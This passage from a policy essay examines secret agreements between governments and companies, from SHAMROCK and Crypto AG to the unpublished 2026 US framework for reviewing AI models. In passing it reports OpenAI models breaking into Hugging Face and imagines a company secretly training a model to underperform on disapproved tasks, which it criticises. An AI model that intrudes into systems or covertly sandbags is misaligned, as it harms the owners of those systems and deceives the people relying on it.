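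This arrangement was much less secret than the other two. Companies could read the national rules, apply for licences and challenge decisions under domestic law. But the bargain behind those rules stayed unpublished, including what Washington had offered or threatened and whether it could ask for more. On 1 January 2024 ASML disclosed that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence to ship certain machines to China. Reporters learned that American officials had asked for some of those shipments to stop, but outsiders could not check whether the 2023 understanding covered the request.

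The official silence may have softened China's response but did not prevent it. In early July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its rules, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. Chinese officials said the measure targeted no country. Because they, like the Dutch and Japanese, had not named an opponent, all the governments could keep trading in most other goods.

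### Telegrams given on an official's word

During the Second World War, American military censors could read every international telegram. In August 1945 the Army sent two men to New York to ask the telegraph companies to let it keep some of that access. The Senate's Church Committee reconstructed their visit in *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*.

An ITT official refused the Army's request "very definitely and finally". Western Union agreed, unless the attorney general ruled the plan illegal. The Army's men then returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company that did not cooperate. ITT's president gave in that day on the same legal condition, and RCA's president was also willing. Lawyers for all three companies had advised against taking part, but the companies began handing over telegrams within weeks. Investigators never found a ruling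 from the attorney general.

The operation, later called SHAMROCK, ran for almost 30 years. It depended on a series of spoken assurances:

- In December 1947 James Forrestal, the defence secretary, told ITT and RCA that the government would not prosecute them, but warned that he could not bind his successors.
- In June 1948 his office asked Congress to make the practice legal. A Senate committee approved the change in a closed session, but the Defense Department did not want an open debate and let the bill die.
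- In 1949 Forrestal's successor, Louis Johnson, renewed the assurances. The companies apparently never asked again.

Few people knew about the arrangement, and the number who fully understood it shrank over time. In 1946 only two or three people at each company knew. Louis Tordella, deputy director of the National Security Agency from 1958 to 1974, believed that no president after Truman had known. In the 1960s, Western Union executives found a government microfilm machine in their transmission room and had to ask whose it was. The courier did not know the basis for the arrangement either.

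The government's use of the telegrams changed without anyone renegotiating the arrangement. The Army had originally wanted the coded messages of foreign governments. At first, the NSA's analysts had to sort so much paper that they could hardly search it for individuals. In the early 1960s the companies began to store messages on magnetic tape, and by 1964 the NSA could search RCA's traffic electronically, including for Americans on its "watch list". That list came to include people active in the civil rights and antiwar movements. In the program's later years, analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. None of the companies ever asked whether the agency wanted only foreign messages, though they said they had believed it did.

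The customers were deceived, and to some extent so were the companies, though they had made themselves easy to deceive. The companies received no money or favours, and their executives said they had acted from patriotism. The arrangement therefore cost the government little and left the companies with no bargaining power over how it used the telegrams. Secrecy also let both sides avoid the debate of 1948, which they might have lost.

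Investigators found SHAMROCK almost by accident. In *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, L. Britt Snider, a lawyer for the committee, recalled getting nowhere with the NSA for weeks until a passing reference to a New York office for copying telegrams turned up in a file on CIA misconduct. The defence secretary ended the operation on 15 May 1975 because, according to the NSA, it no longer produced much of value and the risk of exposure had grown.

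President Ford objected to publication, and Snider had advised against naming the companies because they might face lawsuits and other firms might refuse to help in future. The committee read the names into the public record that November anyway, and customers sued. According to Democracy Now!, the investigation also led Congress to pass the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which required the government to get a special court's permission to conduct such surveillance inside the country.

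Snider, writing in the late 1990s as the CIA's inspector general, concluded that his fears had been exaggerated. Companies had kept cooperating, but their lawyers got involved and responsible officials signed written agreements. But after the attacks of September 2001, telephone companies again helped the NSA without the court orders that the 1978 law provided for, this time relying on written assurances from the administration. Newspapers exposed the programme in 2005, customers sued, and in 2008 Congress shielded the companies from the lawsuits. The written assurances gave the companies better protection than their predecessors had in 1945, but did not lead them to insist on a court order.

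### A Swiss company with hidden owners

Crypto AG sold coding machines to more than 120 countries, and for decades American intelligence could read much of what its customers sent. The arrangement began between two friends, the leading American codebreaker William Friedman and the company's founder Boris Hagelin, who had known each other since the 1930s. They shook hands on a first deal at a Washington club in 1951, according to a Washington Post investigation that the Daily Herald carried as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. Hagelin would sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved, and the US government would compensate him for lost sales. A declassified NSA paper contains a draft agreement from that year for $700,000.

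The start date is less certain than the handshake suggests, because American agencies argued over the terms for years. The National Security Archive (2020) points to Friedman's visit to Switzerland in February 1955 as the likely occasion of the first agreement to weaken machines for particular customers. By 1957 the plan was for three levels of security, with the strongest for Western-leaning countries and the weakest for those that might lean towards Moscow. Secret marks on the instruction booklets would distinguish them. Hagelin was growing tired of the limits, which were losing him business to the German firm Siemens, and he considered selling the company.

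The United States kept him in the arrangement with payments that included $855,000 in 1960 and a yearly retainer. In 1967 Crypto launched an electronic machine whose workings the NSA had designed. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company for about $5.75 million through a law firm in Liechtenstein. The arrangement, which had begun as a promise to hold back good machines, now involved selling bad ones. At times in the 1980s, Crypto machines carried about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded.

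Several friendly intelligence services knew of the arrangement, but only one member of Crypto's new board did. Customers were paying for machines with weaknesses that exposed their messages, and most of the staff did not know this. When an engineer fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines, the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's messages, and the company fired him. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, who knew nothing of the arrangement. He spent nine months in prison before the company paid $1 million, which the BND supplied, for his release.

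After Bühler began talking to reporters, at least six countries suspended or cancelled contracts. The BND feared a scandal in Europe and sold its share to the CIA in 1993 for $17 million. But Iran, which had the most reason to be suspicious, started buying again almost immediately. The CIA remained the owner until 2018.

Much of this comes from an internal CIA history, of which the reporters could publish only excerpts. Its writers had every reason to call the operation a triumph. A Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services obtained a copy and judged it authentic, although it found factual errors about Switzerland. In *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the committee added a part of the story that the journalists had only suspected.

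Switzerland's foreign intelligence service knew from the autumn of 1993 that American and German agencies owned the company. When the Swiss federal police investigated the ownership in 1994, the service told them it had no evidence of foreign control. The police gave up the next year without finding the owners. The service later obtained technical details with American consent and used them to read other countries' messages. In 2017 the service's director refused to accept a note about this, and no defence minister heard of it until 2019.

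The committee found the cooperation legal, but held that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for Crypto's activities and that the service should have told its ministers. Exposure did the most harm to people who had not made the deal. After the story broke, the Swiss government suspended decisions on export licences for the firms that had bought Crypto's business. One of them, Crypto International, said it had known nothing of the CIA's role. The committee thought the open-ended delay probably violated the government's duty of good faith.

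### What survival can and can't show

Historians can study only the secret agreements that came to light, and most of these did so partly by luck. Such cases are therefore weak evidence that secret agreements work, even though several of them lasted for decades.

| Agreement | Time before outsiders had good evidence | How they got it |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter missiles | About 18 years for a hedged promise, 26 for a full admission | Declassified files, then the participants |
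| Nixon and Meir | Two to three decades | Historians' research and declassified files |
| Chip-making tools | Hours | Unnamed people who spoke to reporters |
| SHAMROCK | 30 years | A passing reference in a CIA file |
| CIA ownership of Crypto AG | 50 years, though rumours began in the 1970s | A leaked internal history |

An invented example shows how far this can distort the record. Suppose governments and companies make 100 secret agreements, of which 40 last and 60 collapse within a year. Lasting agreements produce files and witnesses, so outsiders eventually learn about half of them, or 20. Collapsed agreements may leave only a few notes, so outsiders learn about 5 per cent of them, or three. The record would then contain 20 successes out of 23 agreements, a success rate of 87 per cent, when the true rate is 40 per cent.

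The public record can also understate the success rate. An agreement that still works may stay secret, while a party that feels cheated has a reason to talk, as American and Japanese officials did about their side letter on chips. If outsiders learned of half the failures and only a tenth of the successes, they would know of four successes out of 34 agreements, or 12 per cent. Nobody knows which effect is stronger, so a list of famous cases can't show how often such agreements succeed.

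A few failed approaches are on record because later ones succeeded. French intelligence, together with the Germans, offered to buy Crypto in 1967, and Hagelin turned the offer down. We know this because he told the CIA, which later bought the company and wrote its history. ITT's first refusal in 1945 survived in a file that an NSA employee produced in March 1976, months after the agency had assured the Senate it had searched its records. The companies had decided at the outset not to keep documents, according to a statement by the Church Committee (1975). If ITT had held out and the Army had given up, there might be no trace of the attempt.

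Swiss investigators were also lucky, because the foreign intelligence service's papers on Crypto had survived in a converted military bunker, partly thanks to a new director who ordered his staff in 2001 to stop destroying files. The committee called the papers' survival fortunate and warned that it could not expect equally good records of other operations. Staff of the successor agency had still destroyed papers on dealings with foreign services between 2011 and 2014.

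Even a correct count of lasting agreements would not show how many succeeded. SHAMROCK lasted partly because nobody reviewed it. Tordella told Snider that years could pass without his hearing anything about it, and by the end even the NSA thought it produced little. Crypto lost money from the 1990s and stayed in business on American subsidies, while many of its customers never got round to replacing their machines. An open programme with such results would have faced questions about its budget. The Jupiter promise, by contrast, did what both governments wanted in only six months.

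Researchers could get a better estimate by counting proposals instead of agreements. They would need an archive of every secret proposal one agency made in a given period, including those that companies or foreign governments refused. No such archive on AI is open to them.

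## When a hidden agreement can be legitimate

A secret agreement can achieve what its parties wanted even if they had no right to hide it. The 1962 missile trade got the Jupiter missiles out of Turkey within six months, but the Turkish government had no say in it, and McNamara told Congress that there had been no trade.

People who object to a hidden agreement may have any of three complaints:

- *Consent*: neither the public nor its elected representatives approved it.
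- *Exclusion*: people whom it affects had no part in making it.
- *Judgement*: outsiders can't tell whether it works or whether the parties keep it.

People can object to an agreement because they had no say in it or because they cannot judge it, and one objection can apply without the other. If Congress openly voted for a secret testing programme, the public would have consented through its representatives but could not judge the results. If a company and a government bargained in private and then published every term, anyone could judge the bargain, but the company's competitors would have had no say in it.

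The unpublished August 2026 framework for reviewing new AI models draws all three. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued four agencies for the text, and its *Complaint* (2026) gives examples. Congress had to decide that autumn whether to extend legal protections for companies that share information with GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws, even though its terms were also unpublished. Independent software developers seemed to have no way to become trusted partners with early access to models. A firm's clients could not find out whether it had early access.

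Judgement also matters to the other two complaints. *Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, an article on democratic oversight, points out that elections can check a government only if citizens have a right to information. Public opinion can do so only if people can form their views independently of the government.

### Four tests

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its *maxim*, the general rule behind it, is incompatible with publicity. A rule fails this test if officials cannot announce it without defeating their own purpose or turning everyone against them. The US Defense Department nearly put SHAMROCK to this test in 1948, but dropped its bill to avoid an open debate.

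Kant's test forbids too much if it is applied crudely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a police raid on a local mafia. The police cannot announce the date, but that does not make the raid unjust. The usual solution is to test a more general rule, such as "police may hide the date of a raid until it is over", which most people would accept. Even an official's refusal to confirm that a document exists can pass, provided the rule for when officials may refuse is public and somebody checks that they follow it.

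Kant also said that passing the test does not make a rule just. A ruler strong enough to ignore opposition can announce almost anything without defeating his purpose. Kessler openly told a House committee that the Commerce Department had "tools" to use against companies that did not come forward, but his openness did not make the threat fair.

The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick took nearly the opposite view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He argued that some acts are right only if they stay secret, because they do good when rare but harm when others copy them. If everyone agreed that useful lies were acceptable, for example, people would lose their reluctance to lie. He added that this doctrine should stay fairly secret too. Kissinger's reasoning about Israel was similar, since an open American exception for one country could have encouraged others to want the bomb. But under Sidgwick's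 view, the officials who benefit from a secret also decide whether it does more good than harm, and nobody else knows enough to correct them.

In *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999) accepted that some democratic policies need secrecy but wanted officials to justify it in public. On this view, a government may hide the details of a policy if it openly decided to hide them. For example, voters can debate whether the police should use unmarked cars without learning which cars they are. Unlike Kant's test, a thought experiment that a self-serving official can run alone and will usually pass, Thompson's requires a real debate that the official might lose.

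Thompson's test is weaker when the category of secrets is broad. Voters who approve secrecy for "national security" have approved little that is specific, and officials may later put almost anything in that category. The test therefore works best when the public knows what kind of fact officials will hide, for what purpose and for how long.

*Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* approaches Thompson's argument from another direction. It begins with the idea that citizens should obey a valid law because of who made it, even if they dislike what it requires. They still need to see the law, because they can't follow a rule they haven't read, and they can't confirm that the right body made it if its legal basis is secret too.

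David Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, looked at how a secret is kept instead of what it conceals. He built on an example from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her, what the boss said there is a *shallow secret*. She can ask about it, complain or look for another job. If she doesn't know there was a meeting, what the boss said is a *deep secret*, and vigilance won't help her. Most government secrets lie between the two. Pozen places them by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they find out.

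He concluded that governments can often justify secrets but can rarely justify deep ones. SHAMROCK was very deep, because the companies' customers had no reason to suspect it and only a few officials and executives knew. Officials can make a secret shallower without making it public, for instance by telling a congressional committee. But shallow secrets can still do serious harm. The law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon has drawn attention to those that conceal illegal government conduct. People may know for years that officials are hiding something and still be unable to show that it breaks the law.

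Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane (2006) argue in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* that it is unreasonable to demand full democracy from bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules for people who cannot vote them out. They propose a lower standard. Such an institution should have the ongoing consent of democratic governments, respect basic human rights, do more good than any feasible alternative, and live up to its own stated aims and procedures. It should also give outsiders enough usable information to check all this and to challenge how it is held accountable.

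This standard suits the planned AI incident line between Washington and Beijing, because no electorate chose both governments. It is less demanding than Thompson's, and an institution could meet it while keeping many secrets. For an arrangement within one democracy, though, a lower standard is harder to justify, because Congress could vote on the arrangement.

### What secrecy is good for

Secrecy helps people speak frankly. A company is more likely to tell officials where its safeguards fail if competitors, hackers and plaintiffs' lawyers will not read the answer. Officials can admit they do not understand a technology, and negotiators can change their minds without looking weak. The delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 met behind closed doors for this reason.

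But the delegates then published their text, and the states debated it for months before it took effect. Candour is a good reason to keep discussions and drafts private, at least for a time, but it does not justify hiding the result. Private discussion also has a drawback that matters more when participants have money at stake. The Independent Institute's review of Brian Kogelmann's book *Secret Government* notes that open deliberation may make it harder for special interests to capture the government and lets citizens check whether anyone is representing them. If one of the three developers that commented on a draft of the August framework had asked for a definition that exempted its own next model, nobody outside the discussions could have objected.

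The need for speed is a better argument for secrecy in an emergency. A government that learns that criminals can use a new model to break into hospitals cannot wait for public comments. Kennedy and Khrushchev might not have settled the Cuban crisis if legislatures and allies had first debated each offer. This justifies acting before explaining, but only until the emergency ends. It doesn't apply to the August framework, which was a standing procedure that officials spent two months writing.

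Secrecy also lets a leader give way without public humiliation, and lets either side drop an idea that turns out to be foolish. If every early offer became public, supporters would treat it as a promise and opponents as a surrender. When a technology is young, officials may also not want companies to build their plans around a rule that will change in three months. But once people have to act on a rule, they need to know the current version. Agencies can number and date their rules and replace them when they learn more. Kennedy needed secrecy only for the few months before the Jupiters left Turkey, but the secret lasted more than a quarter of a century.

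The strongest argument for secrecy is that disclosure can help attackers. A detailed account of how a model broke into a power company's network could show others how to do it again. The Microsoft researchers who found a flaw in DNA screening software had good reason to keep it secret until the suppliers had a fix. Publishing a test can also ruin it, because developers may train their models on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and the scores then mean little.

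None of this justifies hiding how long a review takes, which office decides or how a company can object. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that officials might have good reasons to classify the tests, but he told *SCOOP* that "there is no good reason to hide how the program works" (Mitchell, 2026).

Keeping procedures secret can make systems less safe. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI and two independent research groups published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Protect Democracy argues that the people now working on defences cannot know whether the government's review tests for this kind of failure, or whether their work duplicates or conflicts with undisclosed federal requirements. According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), the final framework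 had no process for companies to tell the public about such incidents before a model's release. Outsiders might have pointed out this gap if they had read the draft.

### The reasons the White House gave

On 3 August, before the companies had seen the final text, a White House official told Axios that the administration was not going to "broadcast" documents to everyone merely because they were unclassified. That explains why officials thought they were allowed to withhold the framework, but not why they wanted to. Mitchell reported that people had defended withholding it on grounds of national security and because the document was still evolving.

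The government gave more formal grounds on 30 October, when it refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Officials said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". They also cited a 2015 law about sharing cybersecurity information and the privacy of the government's internal deliberations.

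The national security claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because that exemption covers only properly classified information. Officials may have classified some or all of the framework later. The deliberations claim might cover comments on a draft, but it fits poorly with a finished procedure that companies are supposed to follow.

The companies do not seem to have full access either. Axios reported that those at the August meeting could not scan or photograph the document and were essentially relying on memory. A company that half-remembers a rule can break it by mistake, and officials may then think it acted in bad faith. The secrecy therefore creates the kind of mistaken suspicion that makes informal agreements hard to keep.

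### The August framework, part by part

The arguments for secrecy apply to some parts of the framework much more than to others.

| Part | What publication could harm | What the tests support |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Nothing | Openness, which the June order already provides |
| Definitions | Very little | Publishing them |
| Thresholds | Developers could aim just below the line | Publishing a plain description but not exact scores |
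| Test content | Attackers could learn methods, and models could train on the questions | Secrecy, with outside experts who can inspect the tests |
| Results | Attackers could use flaws that nobody has fixed | Publishing the verdict at release and the details after repair |
| Trusted partners | Companies' customer lists, and the partners' own security | Publishing the criteria now and most names later |

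Because Trump announced the review in a public order, the framework is a shallow secret. People know it exists, so they can sue for it, write to Congress or complain to reporters. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right have asked for its release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Individual decisions under the framework may be much deeper secrets. If a company agreed to officials' request to delay a model the public had not heard of, outsiders would not know to ask about it.

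Secrecy is hardest to justify for definitions. A hacker would gain nothing from learning what officials mean by "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks", the two phrases that the framework reportedly leaves vague. Kant's test would require officials to announce a rule such as "we will decide which products are covered, and competitors may not see our criteria". Many companies would object, including those that had done nothing wrong. Even OpenAI, which took part in the talks, had wanted something more exact. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked for "defined criteria, timelines" and a process for safe and quick release, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026).

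Officials have a better case for keeping thresholds secret. The June order partly meets Thompson's condition, because the president announced publicly that both the thresholds and the tests would be secret. It falls short because he did not invite a debate and Congress did not vote on it. Officials could still describe the threshold in words, for example as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in common software without human help. Developers would then know roughly where they stood, without having a number they could aim to stay below.

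Almost nobody asks to see the tests, and Protect Democracy, for example, excluded them from its request. But secret tests can be flawed, and Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, objected that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". Officials could meet much of this objection by letting independent experts with security clearances inspect the tests, and by publishing old tests after replacing them.

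Results are different because one of the main purposes of a safety review is to reassure the public. A Semafor column observed that governments do not use secret methods to approve medicines or secret tests for car safety. Drug regulators protect manufacturers' trade secrets, but they tell patients which drugs they have approved and broadly why. AI reviewers could likewise announce that they had tested a model, how long they took and whether they asked for changes. They could hold back the details of a flaw until the developer had fixed it. If a flaw cannot be fixed, they may have to keep the details secret for much longer, but they could still say that it influenced their decision.

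The list of trusted partners is the most difficult item. The government withheld 28 records identifying partners, saying the names come from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. It could also argue that hackers would like to know who holds a powerful model with fewer safeguards. But early access is worth money, and an official who can grant it in secret can reward friends. Protect Democracy also raises the possibility that some foreign countries get special treatment.

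Officials could publish the criteria and the number of partners in each industry immediately, then most of the names once the model's public release ends the partners' head start. They might still withhold the names of partners that keep a less restricted version. Naming partners is plausible, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google are publicly known to take part in Anthropic's own early-access programme.

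The government also withheld a draft executive order from May that contains discussions with government lawyers. It says this is the record that covers the framework's legal authority. Lawyers need privacy to give frank advice, but the public needs to know which law officials finally relied on. *Secret Law* (2018) argues that secret rules threaten democratic accountability, individual liberty and the separation of powers but also serve practical security needs, so some are far worse than others. Hiding a test question is among the less harmful kinds of secrecy. Hiding the legal basis for a review that can delay a company's product is much worse, because a judge or a member of Congress can't tell whether the president has exceeded his powers.

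### Critics who disagree about almost everything else

Juan Londoño (2026) wrote *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* for the libertarian Cato Institute. He argued that people want a second opinion on a company's safety claims, which a hidden review does not give them. If the government approves a model, outsiders may suspect favouritism, and if it blocks one, they may suspect a political grudge. He accepted secrecy for details that could help an attacker, but saw no justification for hiding definitions and criteria. He also asked whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable after the government had cleared its model.

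Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market group, feared a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than Biden's policies, Nolan reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, also criticized the secrecy. "This is not a handshake deal with tech companies," it wrote, because the framework is supposed to protect the public from those companies. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wanted a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI "where it can be seen and questioned", and is a sponsor of a bipartisan bill to do this.

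These critics would write very different frameworks. Thierer wants less government control than Americans for Responsible Innovation does, and they would probably fight over the text once it was published. Their agreement that it should be published is still useful evidence, because it makes the demand hard to dismiss as a tactic by either supporters or opponents of more regulation.

They had not read the document, however, so they could show that its secrecy was harmful but not that its contents were. The Semafor columnist thought the government was probably not hiding anything sinister and that "there isn't a ball to hide yet". If he is right, the document's seven pages contain little. Publishing them might embarrass officials, but companies and legislators would learn how much work remained.

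### May a company set limits on an elected government?

A government can also complain that a company is acting illegitimately. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, though nobody elected its chief executive, Dario Amodei. On a simple view of democracy, elected leaders decide what the armed forces may do, and suppliers sell them the tools.

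That view would go too far if it gave every government a right to every company's labour. In 2016 Pfizer announced that it would stop its drugs from reaching American prisons for use in executions. It did not claim the power to abolish the death penalty, and states that wanted to execute prisoners could look for other suppliers, use other methods or change their laws. Pfizer's refusal made a lawful policy harder to carry out, but voters and legislators still had the final decision.

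A refusal becomes more like a veto when the government has no other supplier. If only three companies could build a system the country needed for its defence, and all three refused the same use, their executives would in effect be setting defence policy. Congress could then pass a law requiring them to supply it, after a public debate in which the companies could make their case. The Pentagon had other suppliers in February 2026, including OpenAI, so it was not in this position.

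It also matters whether the government knows about the limit. If the limit is an open contract term, officials can plan around it, negotiate or buy something else. If a company secretly trained a model to do poor work on tasks the company disapproved of, commanders would be relying on a tool that might fail them. On Pozen's account that would be a deep secret, and a good motive would not excuse it. The D.C. Circuit majority worried about restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, but the company had at least announced its two red lines.

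The public also has an interest in these limits, since citizens may want to know whether a company has agreed or refused to help watch them. They could follow Anthropic's dispute because both sides argued publicly, but what they know about Google's classified terms comes from a news report. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) alleges that the administration has punished AI companies for holding red lines. The two courts that ruled on Anthropic's designations disagreed about the government's motives. If a government can ruin a company for refusing its terms, the company's acceptance is poor evidence that it thought the terms were right.

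### May a government bind the next one?

James Forrestal was honest with the telegraph companies in 1947 when he warned them that he could not bind his successors. Most informal promises by officials have the same problem. A treaty or law stays in force until someone ends it by a known procedure, but a private assurance depends on the next official, who may reject it or never hear of it.

In *Perpetual Peace*, Kant considered a related case. A ruler makes a promise to another state and later wants to escape it. He argues that as sovereign he answers to nobody, and that as the state's highest official he must put its safety first. Kant thought no ruler could announce in advance that he would make this argument, because no other state would then ally with him. By that reasoning, if a government treats every predecessor's promise as worthless, others will soon stop relying on its own promises.

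But in a democracy, voters sometimes elect a new government to reverse what the last one did. In 2015, 47 Republican senators publicly warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke an informal nuclear agreement "with the stroke of a pen", and President Trump withdrew from it in 2018. Whatever one thinks of his decision, Iran had fair warning, and Americans had been able to debate the agreement during an election campaign.

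A successor has less obligation to keep a secret promise than a public one, because voters had no chance to object to it and opponents could not campaign on ending it. The understanding on Israel's nuclear weapons lasted partly because later US presidents chose to continue it. Adam Entous reported in the *New Yorker* in 2018 that every president from Bill Clinton to Trump had signed a secret letter that Israel understood as a promise not to press it to give up those weapons. Each president had therefore at least considered the matter, though voters had not.

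Some informal bargains bind later governments in practice because they are hard to undo. Once the United States had dismantled the Jupiter missiles, the next president could not easily put them back. A government that shared a dangerous model with a foreign partner could not recover it by cancelling the agreement. An official therefore has less excuse for secretly making an irreversible bargain than one a successor can easily cancel.

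For the most part, the US government can easily reverse the American arrangements of 2026. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose export controls on Anthropic's models, and the June order gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. The companies have less freedom, because Anthropic promised to work with the government on future releases, with no known end date. A new administration could drop the framework, keep it or use it against different companies. Londoño wanted Congress to write a framework that could outlast changes of administration. A later Congress could also read that framework before deciding whether to repeal it.

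## Ways to hold the parties to account

Congress has already written disclosure rules for unenforceable promises that the US government makes to foreigners. It passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972, after a subcommittee discovered military base agreements that Congress had never heard of. The act required the State Department to send Congress every binding international agreement that had not gone to the Senate as a treaty. Officials could avoid this duty by making an agreement non-binding, and for fifty years many of them did not have to tell anyone when they did.

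### What the government must report

An amendment that took effect in September 2023 closed part of this gap. Each month the State Department must now send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the text of important non-binding agreements and the legal authority for each. It must also publish most of these agreements within 120 days. Under the law, reprinted in *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (Bradley, 2024), the text includes any side letter.

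An agreement counts as important if it could significantly affect American foreign policy, or if the chair or the senior minority-party member of either committee asks for it in writing. A single opponent of the government can therefore obtain a text, but legislators can only ask for agreements they have heard of. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee asked for the terms on which El Salvador was detaining people the United States had deported. The State Department included the diplomatic notes in its May report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026).

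For *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) collected more than 3,000 non-binding American agreements, over 2,400 of them formal documents such as memorandums of understanding. They sent 23 information requests and sued three departments to get the unpublished ones. Their database held more than 2,300 formal agreements from 1989 to 2019, while the State Department's yearly digest of significant legal developments had mentioned 112 from the same years. If officials judge importance under the new law as strictly as they did for the digest, Congress will see about one formal agreement in twenty.

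The law also exempts non-binding agreements made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, even if they are unclassified. In the lawsuit, the Defense Department identified over 6,000 documents, more than Bradley and his colleagues had found in the rest of the government.

The State Department has reported at least one AI agreement under these rules, an understanding among several countries on responsible military use. It would probably also have to report the terms of the US–Chinese incident line if officials wrote them down. The broader promise that Bessent described in November, to keep humans involved in military decisions, could be exempt, either because it rests on the Defense Department's authority or because it is oral. The act expressly requires officials to write down oral agreements only if they are binding.

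### Whether officials comply

Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined the new system in *International Commitments* (2026). The State Department reported 311 binding and non-binding agreements between October 2023 and March 2025, and 90 of them reached Congress late. The department met the publication deadline about 53 per cent of the time, and 78 per cent of the time for non-binding texts. It had not set up the channel that the 2022 law required for its staff to report lapses. It also rejected a proposal to ask other agencies to confirm that they had sent everything, calling it unreasonable. The auditors checked only agreements that agencies had submitted, so their figures cannot show how many were missing.

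Publication then almost stopped. The State Department posted nothing in the first months of 2025, had caught up a little by July, and stopped again when it cut its staff that month, according to Anderson (2026), in *Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements*. Anderson is an editor at the legal publication Lawfare, whose publisher sued the department in March 2026. On 31 August a federal judge let most of the case proceed. He reasoned that the law entitles the public to these texts, so a publisher that cannot get them has suffered an injury it can sue over.

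Groups that challenged the El Salvador arrangement itself did worse. In March 2026 a court accepted that the arrangement had harmed them but dismissed the case because a ruling would not have repaired the harm, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights v. Department of State*. Outsiders may therefore have a better chance of getting the government to publish an informal agreement than of getting it to stop following one.

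The act does not cover the August review framework or Anthropic's promises to the Commerce Department, because it applies only to agreements with foreign parties. The study by Bradley and colleagues also left out contracts with companies, which domestic law governs. Since the act counts private "foreign entities" as possible parties, the Commerce Department might have to report an important testing agreement with Mistral, a French developer, but not the same agreement with OpenAI. An informal promise by an American company can't be taken to court as a formal contract could, and it is not subject to the reporting that Congress requires for foreign agreements.

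### When a request becomes a threat

American courts limit what officials may informally demand, at least where speech is concerned. In 1956 a Rhode Island commission on harmful reading matter told the state legislature that the issue was "not censorship but one of self-defense" (Reason, *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago*, 2026). The state then created a body that sent distributors lists of books and magazines it considered unfit for young people. The body could not ban anything, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what they had done in response. One distributor withdrew the listed books, and four publishers sued. The Supreme Court ruled for the publishers in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), observing that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" (quoted in Reason,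 2024).

The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to treat insurers' unrelated violations leniently if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices held unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. An official may argue forcefully against a group but may not use state power "to punish or suppress disfavored expression" (quoted in JURIST, *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling*, 2024).

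According to the Congressional Research Service, several appeals courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by considering four factors: the official's words and tone, whether the official had power over the listener, whether the listener took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, reads *Vullo* more strictly. She argues that officials break the rule whenever they deliberately use threats or promises to suppress speech that they could not suppress by law, even if the threat is mild or fails.

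She also expects that many cases will never reach a court, because a company that needs its regulator's goodwill has good reason to comply. The NRA did sue, but in 2025 an appeals court dismissed its claim for damages under qualified immunity, which protects officials from personal liability unless they violated clearly established rights (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The Supreme Court let that decision stand in February 2026 (Foretek, 2026, *Supreme Court Won't Review NRA's Qualified Immunity Case*).

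People whom a company silences at an official's request have an even harder time in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, according to the Reporters Committee, two states and several social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and election fraud. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that the plaintiffs could not seek an order against the officials because they had not shown that official pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals, or that they were likely to be affected again.

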